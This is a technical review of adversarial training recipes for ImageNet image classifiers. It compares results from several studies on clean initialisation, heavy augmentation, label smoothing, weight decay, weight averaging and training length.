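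For most networks, Singh and colleagues downloaded weights that others had trained on ImageNet-1k. No such weights existed for networks with a ConvStem, a small stack of convolutions that replaces the layer that cuts the image into patches. For these, the team gave the ConvStem random weights, copied the rest from the original network, and trained the full network for another 100 epochs without an attack. This brought clean accuracy to within about one percentage point of the original network's.

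Comparisons of training time usually leave out the ordinary training behind this starting point. Before a 50-epoch run, which makes 150 passes per image, ConvNeXt-T has already had about 300 passes in ordinary training, and the ConvStem version has had another 100. Anyone who can download the weights avoids most of this training, but a new architecture has no weights to download.

### Results after 50 epochs

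Singh and colleagues tested clean initialisation and heavy augmentation on three architectures of 22 to 29 million parameters, each with and without a ConvStem. The architectures were ConvNeXt-T, ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which uses ConvNeXt's convolutional blocks but, like a ViT, cuts the image into 16 × 16 patches and keeps the same resolution throughout. All runs lasted 50 epochs with two attack steps, and the learning rate peaked at epoch 10. Each cell gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

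| Network | Random weights, crop-only | Clean initialisation, crop-only | Clean initialisation, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% (64.0%) | 41.6% (69.4%) | 46.5% (71.0%) |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 37.6% (64.2%) | 42.2% (69.1%) | 47.5% (69.1%) |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% (60.5%) | 38.9% (68.0%) | 38.5% (64.5%) |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem | 33.5% (62.1%) | 41.8% (69.5%) | 42.1% (69.5%) |
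| ViT-S | 31.8% (61.5%) | 39.1% (66.8%) | 39.2% (65.2%) |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 34.4% (62.8%) | 44.3% (71.2%) | 44.0% (69.9%) |

Clean initialisation raised every network's robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points and its clean accuracy by 4.9 to 8.4 points. The isotropic networks and the ViTs gained most, which makes sense if they are the hardest to train at the start. Part of the gain must also come from the extra training, since fifty epochs from random weights is a short run. With light augmentation and 110 epochs, Debenedetti and colleagues brought ConvNeXt-T from random weights to 44.4%, above the 41.6% here with clean initialisation and cropping alone.

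Heavy augmentation added 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-T and 5.3 for the version with a ConvStem. The other four networks changed by between −0.4 and +0.3 points, which is no detectable difference, and three of them lost clean accuracy. Size can't explain the difference between the two groups, because ConvNeXt-T is only slightly larger than the others. Singh and colleagues think that isotropic architectures, which include ViT, need longer training before heavy augmentation helps. Their 300-epoch runs provide some evidence on this.

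The table has no column for heavy augmentation from random weights. Singh and colleagues' claim that clean initialisation with strong pre-trained models "allows us to use heavy augmentations" therefore rests, in this study, on one report, in which Debenedetti and colleagues saw ConvNeXt-T collapse on a short schedule. These runs don't show what would have happened to ViT-S or the isotropic ConvNeXt without the pre-trained weights.

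### Crop-only, light and heavy augmentation

The five-point gain for ConvNeXt-T is measured against random cropping alone, which is weaker than the light recipe's augmentation. Singh and colleagues therefore also trained their two main ConvStem networks with light augmentation, again for 50 epochs from clean initialisation.

| Augmentation | ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem: robust | Clean | ViT-S + ConvStem: robust | Clean |
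|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop-only | 42.2% | 69.1% | 44.3% | 71.2% |
| Light | 45.3% | 70.2% | 43.6% | 70.1% |
| Heavy | 47.5% | 69.1% | 44.0% | 69.9% |

More than half of ConvNeXt-T's gain came from adding horizontal flips and colour jitter. Moving from light to heavy augmentation raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. This robust gain is much smaller than the gain over cropping, but it is still larger than sampling error would normally produce when both networks are tested on the same 5,000 images.

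ViT-S shows no trend. Its three results are within 0.7 points of one another, and crop-only augmentation gave the best clean accuracy. If ViT-S had been overfitting the adversarial training images, flips should have helped, because they add variety while hardly making the images harder to fit. After 50 epochs, the model was probably limited by how well it could fit the images. ConvNeXt-T seems to fit them faster and so reach the point where more variety helps.

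### Attacks that were not part of training

Singh and colleagues also tested every network against two attacks not used in its training, an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2 and an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 75. The ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all the changes, so the attack can alter a few pixels a great deal. The table lists accuracy first for crop-only augmentation and then for heavy augmentation, both from clean initialisation.

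| Network | ℓ∞ (trained against) | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 41.6% → 46.5% | 42.4% → 38.1% | 18.9% → 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 42.2% → 47.5% | 42.4% → 47.8% | 19.7% → 24.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 38.9% → 38.5% | 38.3% → 36.5% | 17.0% → 17.7% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem | 41.8% → 42.1% | 46.2% → 47.2% | 26.9% → 28.9% |
| ViT-S | 39.1% → 39.2% | 34.5% → 37.3% | 12.6% → 16.2% |
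| ViT-S + ConvStem | 44.3% → 44.0% | 47.1% → 47.1% | 23.2% → 25.9% |

The two versions of ConvNeXt-T gained about equally against the attack used in training, so the ConvStem's effect showed mainly against other attacks. The plain network lost 4.3 points against ℓ2 attacks and 4.0 against ℓ1 attacks, while the ConvStem version gained 5.4 and 4.9.

Heavy augmentation seems to have made the plain ConvNeXt-T's robustness more specific to ℓ∞ attacks. Singh and colleagues leave open why a ConvStem so strongly affects robustness to other attacks. The ConvStem version also had 100 extra epochs of ordinary training with heavy augmentation.

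The ViT-S results are a small reason to use heavy augmentation even where it doesn't change ℓ∞ robustness. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points under ℓ2 attacks and 3.6 points under ℓ1 attacks, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

### Heavy augmentation from random weights

Several groups have used heavy augmentation without clean initialisation, and training did not collapse. In Debenedetti and colleagues' 110-epoch runs, XCiT-S12, DeiT-S and PoolFormer-M12 all finished training, though with lower robust accuracy than under the light recipe. Longer runs reached much higher robust accuracy.

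*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) describes a ViT-B trained from random weights for 300 epochs with a two-step attack. The researchers used RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing, weight averaging and stochastic depth, and raised the learning rate for 20 epochs. The network reached 76.9% clean accuracy and 54.15% robust accuracy under a mixture of AutoAttack and another strong attack. The best earlier robust accuracy they cited was 47.6%, from the light recipe's largest network. They concluded that large models still benefit from strong augmentation. But they did not train the same ViT-B with light augmentation, and their run also differed from the light recipe in length, architecture and number of attack steps.

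Singh and colleagues suggest that this run succeeded because ViT-B is much larger than the networks that collapsed, and because a 300-epoch schedule allows a slower learning-rate warm-up. A slow warm-up can't be a general requirement, because Liu, Dong and colleagues trained ConvNeXt and Swin networks from random weights for 300 epochs with only five epochs of warm-up. They used RandAugment, Random Erasing and MixUp, and their smallest ConvNeXt, ConvNeXt-S, reached 54.3% robust accuracy on 1,000 images.

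That is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a ConvNeXt needs clean initialisation to train successfully with heavy augmentation, but it is unclear which setting made the difference. ConvNeXt-S has nearly twice as many parameters as ConvNeXt-T. Liu, Dong and colleagues also used three attack steps and no weight decay, and they do not list CutMix among their augmentations. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* still uses the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L trained with this recipe as reference models.

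Over a schedule this long, pre-training may mainly save time. Swin-B reached 57.4% starting from ImageNet-21k weights and 57.3% starting from random weights, and the pre-trained network was already competitive after 100 epochs. Singh and colleagues also found no gain from starting with ImageNet-21k weights instead of ImageNet-1k weights.

Clean initialisation does not guarantee a good result either. Mo and colleagues applied their own recipe to Swin-B on ImageNet-1k, with ordinary pre-training, gradient clipping, CutMix, MixUp and SGD. Robust accuracy was 38.6%, slightly above the best RobustBench entry at the time but almost 19 points below what Liu, Dong and colleagues later got from the same architecture. The optimiser and the length of training seem the most likely causes of the gap.

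Clean initialisation is thus one reliable way to use heavy augmentation in a short run with a small network. Based on what has been tried so far, it is necessary only for ConvNeXt-T.

### How far this answers the light recipe

Debenedetti and colleagues and Singh and colleagues reached opposite advice on augmentation, but they changed much more than the augmentation.

| Setting for ConvNeXt-T | Light recipe | Heavy augmentation with clean initialisation |
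|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | random | ordinarily trained |
| Epochs | 110 | 50 |
| Attack steps | 1 | 2 |
| Passes per image, attack phase only | 220 | 150 |
| ε warm-up | 10 epochs | none listed |
| Weight decay | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Clean accuracy | 71.6% | 71.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 44.4% | 46.5% |

The newer recipe is 2.1 points more robust with the same architecture and fewer passes under attack. Heavy augmentation can therefore be part of a better recipe, which the light recipe's results seemed to rule out, but it may not have caused the improvement.

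The three-way test is better evidence because it varies only the augmentation. In that test, ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem reached 45.3% with light augmentation, less than a point above the light recipe's 44.4% without a ConvStem. The two studies therefore agree fairly well when both use light augmentation, despite their other differences, and most of the newer recipe's lead appears only with heavy augmentation.

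The settings also interact, so no row of the table can be judged alone. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem, trained with heavy augmentation, fell from 47.5% to 27.5% when they raised weight decay to 0.5, the value in the light recipe. A researcher who added heavy augmentation to the light recipe and changed nothing else might well blame the augmentation for the poor result.

The disagreement is milder for ViT-S. It has the same architecture as DeiT-S, which did 5.2 points worse with the ordinary recipe than with the light one. With clean initialisation, heavy augmentation neither helped nor hurt ViT-S in 50 epochs, so there is still no reason to prefer it for this network and training length if only ℓ∞ robustness matters. Singh and colleagues did not train XCiT, the architecture that provides the main evidence for the light recipe, so the 9.4-point loss from heavy augmentation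 on XCiT-S12 remains unexplained.

### What else changed along with the augmentation

Two features of Singh and colleagues' design make it harder to tell how much the augmentation itself helped. One is that nearly all the clean models they started from, including those for the crop-only runs, had already been trained with heavy augmentation. This could bias the comparison either way. The heavily augmented runs continue with the kind of images the network was already trained on, which should make them more stable. But the crop-only runs start with patterns learned from heavily augmented images, so they may already have some of the benefit.

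Singh and colleagues did not try a starting network trained with cropping alone, which would separate these effects. The nearest case is ViT-M, which is between ViT-S and ViT-B in size and started from downloaded weights trained with only three augmentations. It trained adversarially for 50 epochs with heavy augmentation without collapsing, and reached 47.2%. Starting weights trained with heavy augmentation are therefore not essential for stability, at least for this network. The size of the gain for ViT-M is unknown because there was no crop-only run to compare with.

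The other complication is that the "heavy" step may include label smoothing and weight averaging. Singh and colleagues list both among the settings for all their runs, but also among the changes made when they switch to heavy augmentation. If the second description is right, the gains of 4.9 and 5.3 points come from all these changes combined. Label smoothing and averaging probably contribute little, because they saw little or no effect from averaging, and removing label smoothing changed the result for ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem by only 0.1 points.

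Liu, Dong and colleagues provide independent support by adding the components to Swin-S one at a time. Without label smoothing or weight averaging, RandAugment raised robust accuracy from 48.7% to 49.7%, and MixUp then raised it to 54.9%. On 1,000 images, only the second gain is larger than sampling error. MixUp changes the labels as well as the images, so it is unclear whether the network gained from more varied images or from softer labels.

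## Label smoothing, weight decay and weight averaging

Recipes with heavy augmentation usually also use label smoothing, weight decay and weight averaging to reduce overfitting. All three can raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, label smoothing and weight averaging have made almost no measurable difference, but one change to weight decay lowered accuracy by 20 points.

### Adding the components one at a time

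Liu, Dong and colleagues tested label smoothing, weight decay and weight averaging in the same series of Swin-S runs that showed the large gain from MixUp. These runs used AdamW with a peak learning rate of 0.0005 and batches of 512 images. The table lists the 2023 preprint's results on 1,000 validation images. The three weight decay rows are alternatives, and the last row returns to a weight decay of zero.

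| Recipe | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the components | 73.9% | 53.8% | 50.3% | 48.7% |
| Add RandAugment | 74.5% | 55.7% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| Add MixUp | 76.4% | 60.4% | 56.8% | 54.9% |
| Add label smoothing of 0.1 | 76.9% | 61.4% | 57.9% | 55.4% |
| Add weight decay of 0.01 | 77.1% | 60.5% | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| Add weight decay of 0.05 | 76.7% | 60.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
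| Add weight decay of 0.1 | 76.7% | 58.3% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Zero weight decay, add weight averaging | 76.6% | 61.5% | 58.4% | 55.6% |

MixUp's gain is about as large under FGSM and PGD as under AutoAttack. Each image accounts for 0.1 points of accuracy. Under AutoAttack, label smoothing led to five more images being classified correctly and weight averaging to two more, both well within sampling error. Every weight decay value lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, but only the drop with a weight decay of 0.1 is clear under all three attacks.

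Each run kept the components added in earlier runs, so the results don't show what each component would do alone. Label smoothing, for example, was added after MixUp, which had already softened most of the labels.

### What label smoothing is for

The usual argument for label smoothing is that some labels are wrong or ambiguous. A photograph of a desk may show a laptop, a mug and a lamp, but ImageNet gives it one label. If that label is "mug", a network can put all its probability on it only by memorising which object was labelled. Smoothing reduces how much this memorising lowers the training loss. Liu, Dong and colleagues expect smoothing to limit robust overfitting for the same reason, and to make the network less overconfident on altered images.

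Ambiguous labels are common on ImageNet. The same group also tested a robust Swin-S on ImageNet-Real, a relabelled version of the validation set that allows several labels per image. The model's clean accuracy was 82.6% with the new labels and 75.8% with the original ones. Label smoothing is a crude remedy for ambiguous labels because it spreads probability evenly over the other classes, whether or not they appear in the image. In a photo of a desk with a laptop on it, for example, "laptop" gets no more probability than "shark".

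Label smoothing helps a little on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues, in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, varied the amount of smoothing for two networks there. Singh and colleagues did the same on ImageNet with their two main ConvStem networks, using clean initialisation, heavy augmentation and 50 epochs. The table lists robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Smoothing | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | ViT-S + ConvStem, ImageNet | ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem, ImageNet |
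|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.5% | 52.2% | 44.0% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 48.8% | 52.7% | 44.0% | 47.5% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 53.0% | 44.2% | 47.3% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are below one point, but they appear in both networks and clean accuracy stays the same. Stronger smoothing brought no further benefit. On ImageNet, the largest difference is 0.2 points, or ten images out of 5,000, and its direction differs between the two networks.

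The lack of effect on ImageNet has two likely explanations, though nobody has tested either: MixUp and CutMix already soften the labels in these runs, and smoothing matters most when a network is confident. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 under attack. Smoothing of 0.1 changes the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's score from −0.6 to about −0.5. This makes the gradient somewhat smaller but barely changes its direction, and AdamW largely cancels out changes in the gradient's overall size. The direction changes much more when the probability is close to 0.9. A network that memorises CIFAR-10 reaches that level on many training images, but a network that struggles to fit ImageNet under attack seldom does.

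### How label smoothing can feign robustness

Without adversarial training, label smoothing can make a network look robust when it isn't. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Fu, Chen and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with smoothing of 0.9, which lowers the target for the correct class to only 0.19. They chose 0.9 because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD. They compared the network with an adversarially trained one at ε = 8/255.

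| Attack | Adversarial training | Label smoothing only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 94.7% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.3% | 64.0% |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 51.2% | 74.8% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 50.3% | 25.0% |
| APGD on the cross-entropy loss | 49.4% | 6.9% |
| ODI, 20 restarts | 49.1% | 0.2% |

The smoothed network looks far more robust than the adversarially trained one under ordinary PGD, but it has almost no robustness under ODI, an attack that restarts from 20 deliberately varied points. The adversarially trained network scores about the same under every attack.

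To explain this, Fu and colleagues rewrite the smoothed loss in terms of margins. The margin M_i is the score of the correct class minus the score of a wrong class i. With smoothing α and K classes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i} M_i + \log\Big(1+\sum_{i} e^{-M_i}\Big)$$

where both sums run over the wrong classes. The logarithm falls as the margins grow, so ordinary training keeps widening them. The other term rises with the margins and eventually stops their growth. If all margins are equal, the loss is lowest at

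$$M = \log\Big(1 + \frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

For CIFAR-10's ten classes, this is about 4.5 with smoothing of 0.1 and 0.75 with smoothing of 0.9. The scores that Fu and colleagues measured fit these values. They ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing, from −0.55 to 4.5 with smoothing of 0.1, and from −0.08 to 0.7 with smoothing of 0.9.

When the scores vary this little, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to where the network makes mistakes, and an attack that follows it in small steps gets stuck. This would explain why 20 small steps did worse than 10 larger ones, and why restarts helped so much. The adversarial examples exist, but simple PGD doesn't find them. Fu and colleagues also found that the smoothed network could not withstand adversarial examples made for an ordinary network.

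This problem is much less likely to affect the ImageNet measurements, because they combine smoothing of 0.1 or 0.2 with adversarial training and use AutoAttack, whose first component alone was enough to reveal the weakness of the network in the table. Pang and colleagues checked their CIFAR-10 gains with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class and no gradients. With smoothing of 0.2, accuracy under RayS rose by 0.3 points for ResNet-18 and 0.2 for WRN-34-10. These gains are smaller than the 0.7 and 0.8 points under AutoAttack, so part of an already small benefit may not be real. Gains from label smoothing that are reported under PGD alone deserve more suspicion.

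### Weight decay on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is sensitive to weight decay. Pang and colleagues compared the settings of about twenty published methods and found that weight decay was commonly set to 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. They then trained the same Wide ResNet with each value.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
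| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

Changing the weight decay raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points and hardly affected clean accuracy. Many proposed improvements to adversarial training are smaller than that, so a new method may seem better only because it used a different weight decay. For TRADES, increasing weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raised robust accuracy from 50.9% to 53.8%.

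With low weight decay, the network learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. Overfitting doesn't fully explain the difference, because a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the most robust network when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate early, before overfitting set in. Plots of the network's predictions around test images suggest that higher weight decay moves the decision boundary further from the images.

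### Opposite results on ImageNet

Raising weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 also increased robust accuracy by three points in the light recipe of Debenedetti and colleagues. Singh and colleagues tested both values and a smaller one with clean initialisation and heavy augmentation.

| Weight decay | ViT-S + ConvStem | ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 44.0% | 47.2% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% | 47.5% |
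| 0.5 | 37.2% | 27.5% |

A weight decay of 0.5, the best value for the light recipe, lowered robustness by 6.8 points for ViT-S and 20 points for ConvNeXt-T. Singh and colleagues write in their main text that varying weight decay and label smoothing around the defaults has no impact on robustness, which is true of label smoothing and the lower weight decay but not of 0.5.

The contradiction probably comes from how the two groups trained their networks. The architecture can't be the main reason, because Debenedetti and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T without a ConvStem at a weight decay of 0.5, and it reached 44.4%, the best result among their small networks.

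### How strong the decay really is

Each AdamW update shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, the learning rate times the weight decay, so doubling the learning rate doubles the shrinkage at the same weight decay. The shrinkage per epoch also depends on the batch size, which determines the number of updates. The table compares the two recipes at their peak learning rates.

| | Light recipe, XCiT-S12 | Heavy augmentation, clean initialisation |
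|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Batch size | 512 | 1,392 |
| Updates per epoch | about 2,500 | about 920 |
| Shrinkage per update, weight decay 0.05 | 0.0025% | 0.005% |
| Shrinkage per update, weight decay 0.5 | 0.025% | 0.05% |
| Shrinkage per epoch, weight decay 0.5 | 46% | 37% |

Each update shrinks the weights twice as much in the recipe that failed at 0.5, but this recipe makes far fewer updates, so it shrinks them less per epoch. It also trains for 50 epochs instead of 110. The stronger shrinkage per update therefore seems unlikely to explain the failure.

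The comparison also holds for the light recipe's ConvNeXt-T. Debenedetti and colleagues trained it with a larger batch, whose size they don't state, and raised the learning rate in proportion. Doubling the batch size and learning rate halves the number of updates per epoch and doubles the shrinkage in each, so the shrinkage per epoch stays the same. Weight decay must have shrunk this model's weights by more than 0.025% per update, and possibly by more than Singh and colleagues' 0.05%, yet the model trained well.

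The CIFAR-10 runs also suggest that strong weight shrinkage is not harmful in itself. Pang and colleagues used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, so a weight decay of 0.0005 shrinks the weights by 0.005% per update. Momentum carries part of each update over into later ones, which raises the shrinkage to about 0.05% at the usual setting of 0.9. The weights shrank at the same rate in the failed ImageNet runs, although SGD and AdamW differ in other ways.

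### Why 0.5 might fail

One possible explanation is that strong weight decay cancels the benefit of clean initialisation. If no gradient updates were made, the share of the starting weights left at the end of training would be

$$\prod_t (1-\eta_t\lambda) \approx \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_t \eta_t\Big)$$

In Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch runs, the learning rate averages about half its peak over roughly 46,000 updates, so it sums to about 23. The share of the starting weights left at the end is 89% with a weight decay of 0.005, 32% with 0.05, and about 0.001% with 0.5. At 0.5, only a tenth is left by the end of the ten-epoch warm-up. Gradient updates can rebuild useful weights as they shrink, so these shares don't measure how much the network forgets. But at 0.5 the network has to relearn nearly everything during adversarial training. The light recipe starts from random weights, so it has no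 earlier training to lose.

The results fit this explanation fairly well. At a weight decay of 0.5, ViT-S with a ConvStem reached 37.2%, closer to the 34.4% it reached from random weights with crop-only augmentation than to its usual 44.0%. ConvNeXt-T reached only 27.5%, below the 37.6% it reached from random weights with crop-only augmentation. It was also the network that failed to train when Singh and colleagues combined random weights with heavy augmentation, and a ConvNeXt-T that loses its pre-trained weights early would be in much the same position.

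Too much regularisation could also be the cause. If high weight decay made up for the missing heavy augmentation in the light recipe, as Debenedetti and colleagues suggest, the same value could cause underfitting in a recipe that keeps heavy augmentation. The Swin-S runs of Liu, Dong and colleagues offer some support, since they used RandAugment and MixUp and did best with no weight decay. They started from random weights, so lost pre-training can't explain that result. But the highest value they tested was 0.1, which led to a drop of only 1.7 points. It is unclear whether the effect would grow to 20 points at 0.5.

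Training at 0.5 may also be unstable. PoolFormer-M12 collapsed at this value under the light recipe, without heavy augmentation or pre-trained weights. Singh and colleagues report only robust accuracy for their runs at 0.5, which makes it harder to tell an unstable run from one that underfits.

No one has tested these explanations directly. A run with clean initialisation, light augmentation and a weight decay of 0.5 would help to separate them. If it also failed, heavy augmentation would not be the cause. Values between 0.05 and 0.5 would also be useful to test, because the best setting may lie between them. Until then, 0.05 is the safer choice for a recipe with clean initialisation and heavy augmentation. Anyone who changes the learning rate or batch size should recalculate the shrinkage.

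### Weight averaging

Weight averaging made CutMix effective on CIFAR-10, where Rebuffi and colleagues gained about five points from it. On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues saw "little to no effect" on robustness from weight averaging, though they give no figures. The gain of two images in the Swin-S runs is consistent with this.

Singh and colleagues' paper gives the decay rate of the weight average as 0.9999 in the main text and 0.999 in the appendix. At about 920 updates per epoch, a rate of 0.999 averages over roughly the last epoch, while 0.9999 averages over the last 11. Liu, Dong and colleagues used 0.9998, which covers about two epochs at their batch size.

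The learning-rate schedule may explain why averaging does so little. Averaging can help only if the late weights still differ from one another. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the weights could keep changing for more than 100 epochs after the learning rate fell. The ImageNet runs use a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly towards zero. One epoch before the end of a 50-epoch run, the learning rate is at about 0.15% of its peak, so an average over the last epoch combines nearly identical weights. An average over the last 11 epochs combines weights that differ more, since the learning rate is still at about 17% of its peak when that period begins, but it also includes weights from a less fully trained network.

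This too is a hypothesis. Testing it would require training on ImageNet with heavy augmentation and a learning rate that stays constant late in training, then comparing the averaged weights with the final ones. Weight averaging adds little overhead, so it is reasonable to keep it with the usual cosine schedule, but there is not much reason to expect it to raise robust accuracy there.

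## Training for 300 epochs instead of 50 or 100

Singh and colleagues raised robust accuracy by 2 to 6 points when they extended adversarial training with heavy augmentation from 50 to 300 epochs. The longer runs took six times the compute. They did not try the long schedule with lighter augmentation, so their results don't show whether longer training helps on its own or only with heavy augmentation.

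### What a longer schedule changes

The learning rate first climbs to its peak over W epochs, then follows half a cosine wave down to zero. In a run of T epochs, the learning rate at epoch t after the warm-up is

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(t-W)}{T-W}\right)$$

The learning rate peaks at 0.001 in both runs, at epoch 10 in the short one and epoch 20 in the long one. The rest of the schedule is stretched to fit the length of the run.

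| | 50 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs with the learning rate above half its peak | 25 | 150 |
| Final epochs with the learning rate below a tenth of its peak | 8 | 57 |
| Weight updates | about 46,000 | about 276,000 |
| Times the network sees each photograph | 50 | 300 |

At epoch 50 of a 300-epoch run, the learning rate is still at 97% of its peak, so a checkpoint from that point is a poor guide to the results of a full 50-epoch run.

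The long run also preserves less of the starting network. Without gradient updates, a weight decay of 0.05 would shrink the starting weights to 32% of their original size after 50 epochs and to 0.1% after 300. Clean initialisation should matter less in longer training, because the network has to relearn more of what it started with and has more time to do so.

### Why heavy augmentation should need more epochs

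With MixUp and CutMix, the network seldom trains on an unmixed photograph. If every batch is mixed and the two methods are equally likely, a given photograph makes up at least 90% of a training image roughly a dozen times in 50 epochs and about 70 times in 300. Under light augmentation, the network gets 50 unmixed views of each photograph in 50 epochs.

The extra variety from heavy augmentation should help late in training, when memorisation becomes the greater danger. Heavy augmentation should therefore do better relative to light augmentation in long runs than in short ones. Testing this requires short and long runs with each kind of augmentation.

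### Results for small and base-size networks

The table shows the six small networks, all with clean initialisation, heavy augmentation and two attack steps.

| Network | Robust accuracy, 50 → 300 epochs | Gain | Clean accuracy, 50 → 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.5% → 48.6% | +2.1 | 71.0% → 72.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 47.5% → 49.5% | +2.0 | 69.1% → 72.7% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 38.5% → 44.2% | +5.7 | 64.5% → 69.0% |
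| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S + ConvStem | 42.1% → 45.9% | +3.8 | 69.5% → 70.2% |
| ViT-S | 39.2% → 44.0% | +4.8 | 65.2% → 69.2% |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 44.0% → 48.1% | +4.1 | 69.9% → 72.5% |

Every network improved on both measures, which suggests that all six were still underfitting after 50 epochs. The four networks that heavy augmentation had not helped over 50 epochs gained about twice as much as the two ConvNeXt-T networks. Singh and colleagues had expected this. They contrast these gains with the results of Mo and colleagues, who saw no benefit from extending training to 80 epochs on small datasets.

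Longer training improved robustness much less against attacks that the networks had not trained on. Without a ConvStem, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks changed by at most 0.2 points. Under ℓ1 attacks, the accuracy of these networks stayed the same for ConvNeXt-T and fell by 1.1 points for ViT-S and 2.8 points for the isotropic ConvNeXt-S. The versions with a ConvStem gained 0.6 to 3.3 points under ℓ2 attacks.

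The long runs for base-size networks (87 to 89 million parameters) lasted 250 epochs. They raised robust accuracy from 52.58% to 54.66% for ViT-B with a ConvStem and from 54.38% to 56.14% for ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem. Clean accuracy rose by 1.9 and 0.6 points, respectively.

There are no results for these networks at intermediate training lengths, so it is unclear where the gains level off. A 100-epoch run might already achieve most of the gains.

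### Long runs without clean initialisation

Results from other groups support the idea that clean initialisation matters less in long training runs. Liu and colleagues trained ViT-S from random weights for 300 epochs with three attack steps and heavy augmentation, and it reached 43.7% on 1,000 images. With clean initialisation and two attack steps, the same architecture reached 44.0%. In 50-epoch runs with crop-only augmentation, clean initialisation had raised ViT-S's score by 7.3 points.

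The same comparison for ConvNeXt-B shows how much training time a good starting point can save. Liu and colleagues trained the network for 300 epochs from random weights, and Singh and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at 55.8%. Their own ConvNeXt-B, without a ConvStem, reached 54.3% after 50 epochs from clean initialisation. The longer run made eight times as many passes per image during adversarial training and scored 1.5 points higher.

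### What the extra compute buys

With two attack steps, each epoch takes three passes per image, so training ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem takes 50 × 3 = 150 passes per image for 50 epochs and 300 × 3 = 900 for 300 epochs. A third attack step raises the 300-epoch total to 300 × 4 = 1,200.

| Network and augmentation | Epochs | Attack steps | Passes per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
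| ConvNeXt-T, light recipe | 110 | 1 | 220 | 44.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T, heavy | 50 | 2 | 150 | 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T, heavy | 300 | 2 | 900 | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem, heavy | 50 | 1 | 100 | 46.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem, heavy | 50 | 2 | 150 | 47.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem, heavy | 300 | 2 | 900 | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem, heavy | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 50.2% |

The gains from longer training shrink quickly. Going from 100 to 150 passes added 1.1 points, while the next 750 passes added 2.0 and the last 300 added 0.7. That last gain is 35 of the 5,000 test images. For ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem, a third attack step in the 250-epoch run raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

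The plain ConvNeXt-T is the fairest comparison with the light recipe because the architecture is the same. It leads by 4.2 points after 300 epochs, but it already had half of that lead after 50. The longer schedule added the other half and took six times the compute.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12, which needs about as much computation per image as ConvNeXt-T, for 220 epochs in 19.5 hours on a 64-core pod of Google's TPUv4 chips. At the same speed, 150 epochs would take about 13 hours, 900 about 80 hours, and 1,200 more than 100 hours.

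For ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem, the ordinary training that produced the starting weights adds about 400 passes, bringing the totals to 550 for the 50-epoch run and 1,300 for the 300-epoch run. With that training included, the longer run takes 2.4 times as much compute as the shorter one. Anyone who has to train the starting network themselves therefore has more reason to continue for 300 epochs, and can no longer assume that the 50-epoch recipe takes less compute than the light one.

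A larger network is often a better use of compute than a longer schedule. ConvNeXt-S with a ConvStem reached 52.4% in 50 epochs, 3 points higher than the 300-epoch ConvNeXt-T run, with about a third of the compute. ConvNeXt-S needs 1.9 times as much computation per image as ConvNeXt-T, so its 150 passes require about as much compute as 290 passes of ConvNeXt-T. The long schedule makes most sense when the finished network has to stay small.

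Testing on larger images can also provide some of the gain without more training. Singh and colleagues tested their 300-epoch ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem on images of 288 × 288 pixels instead of 224 × 224, and robust accuracy rose from 49.5% to 50.8%. The larger images take about 65% more computation each time the network runs.

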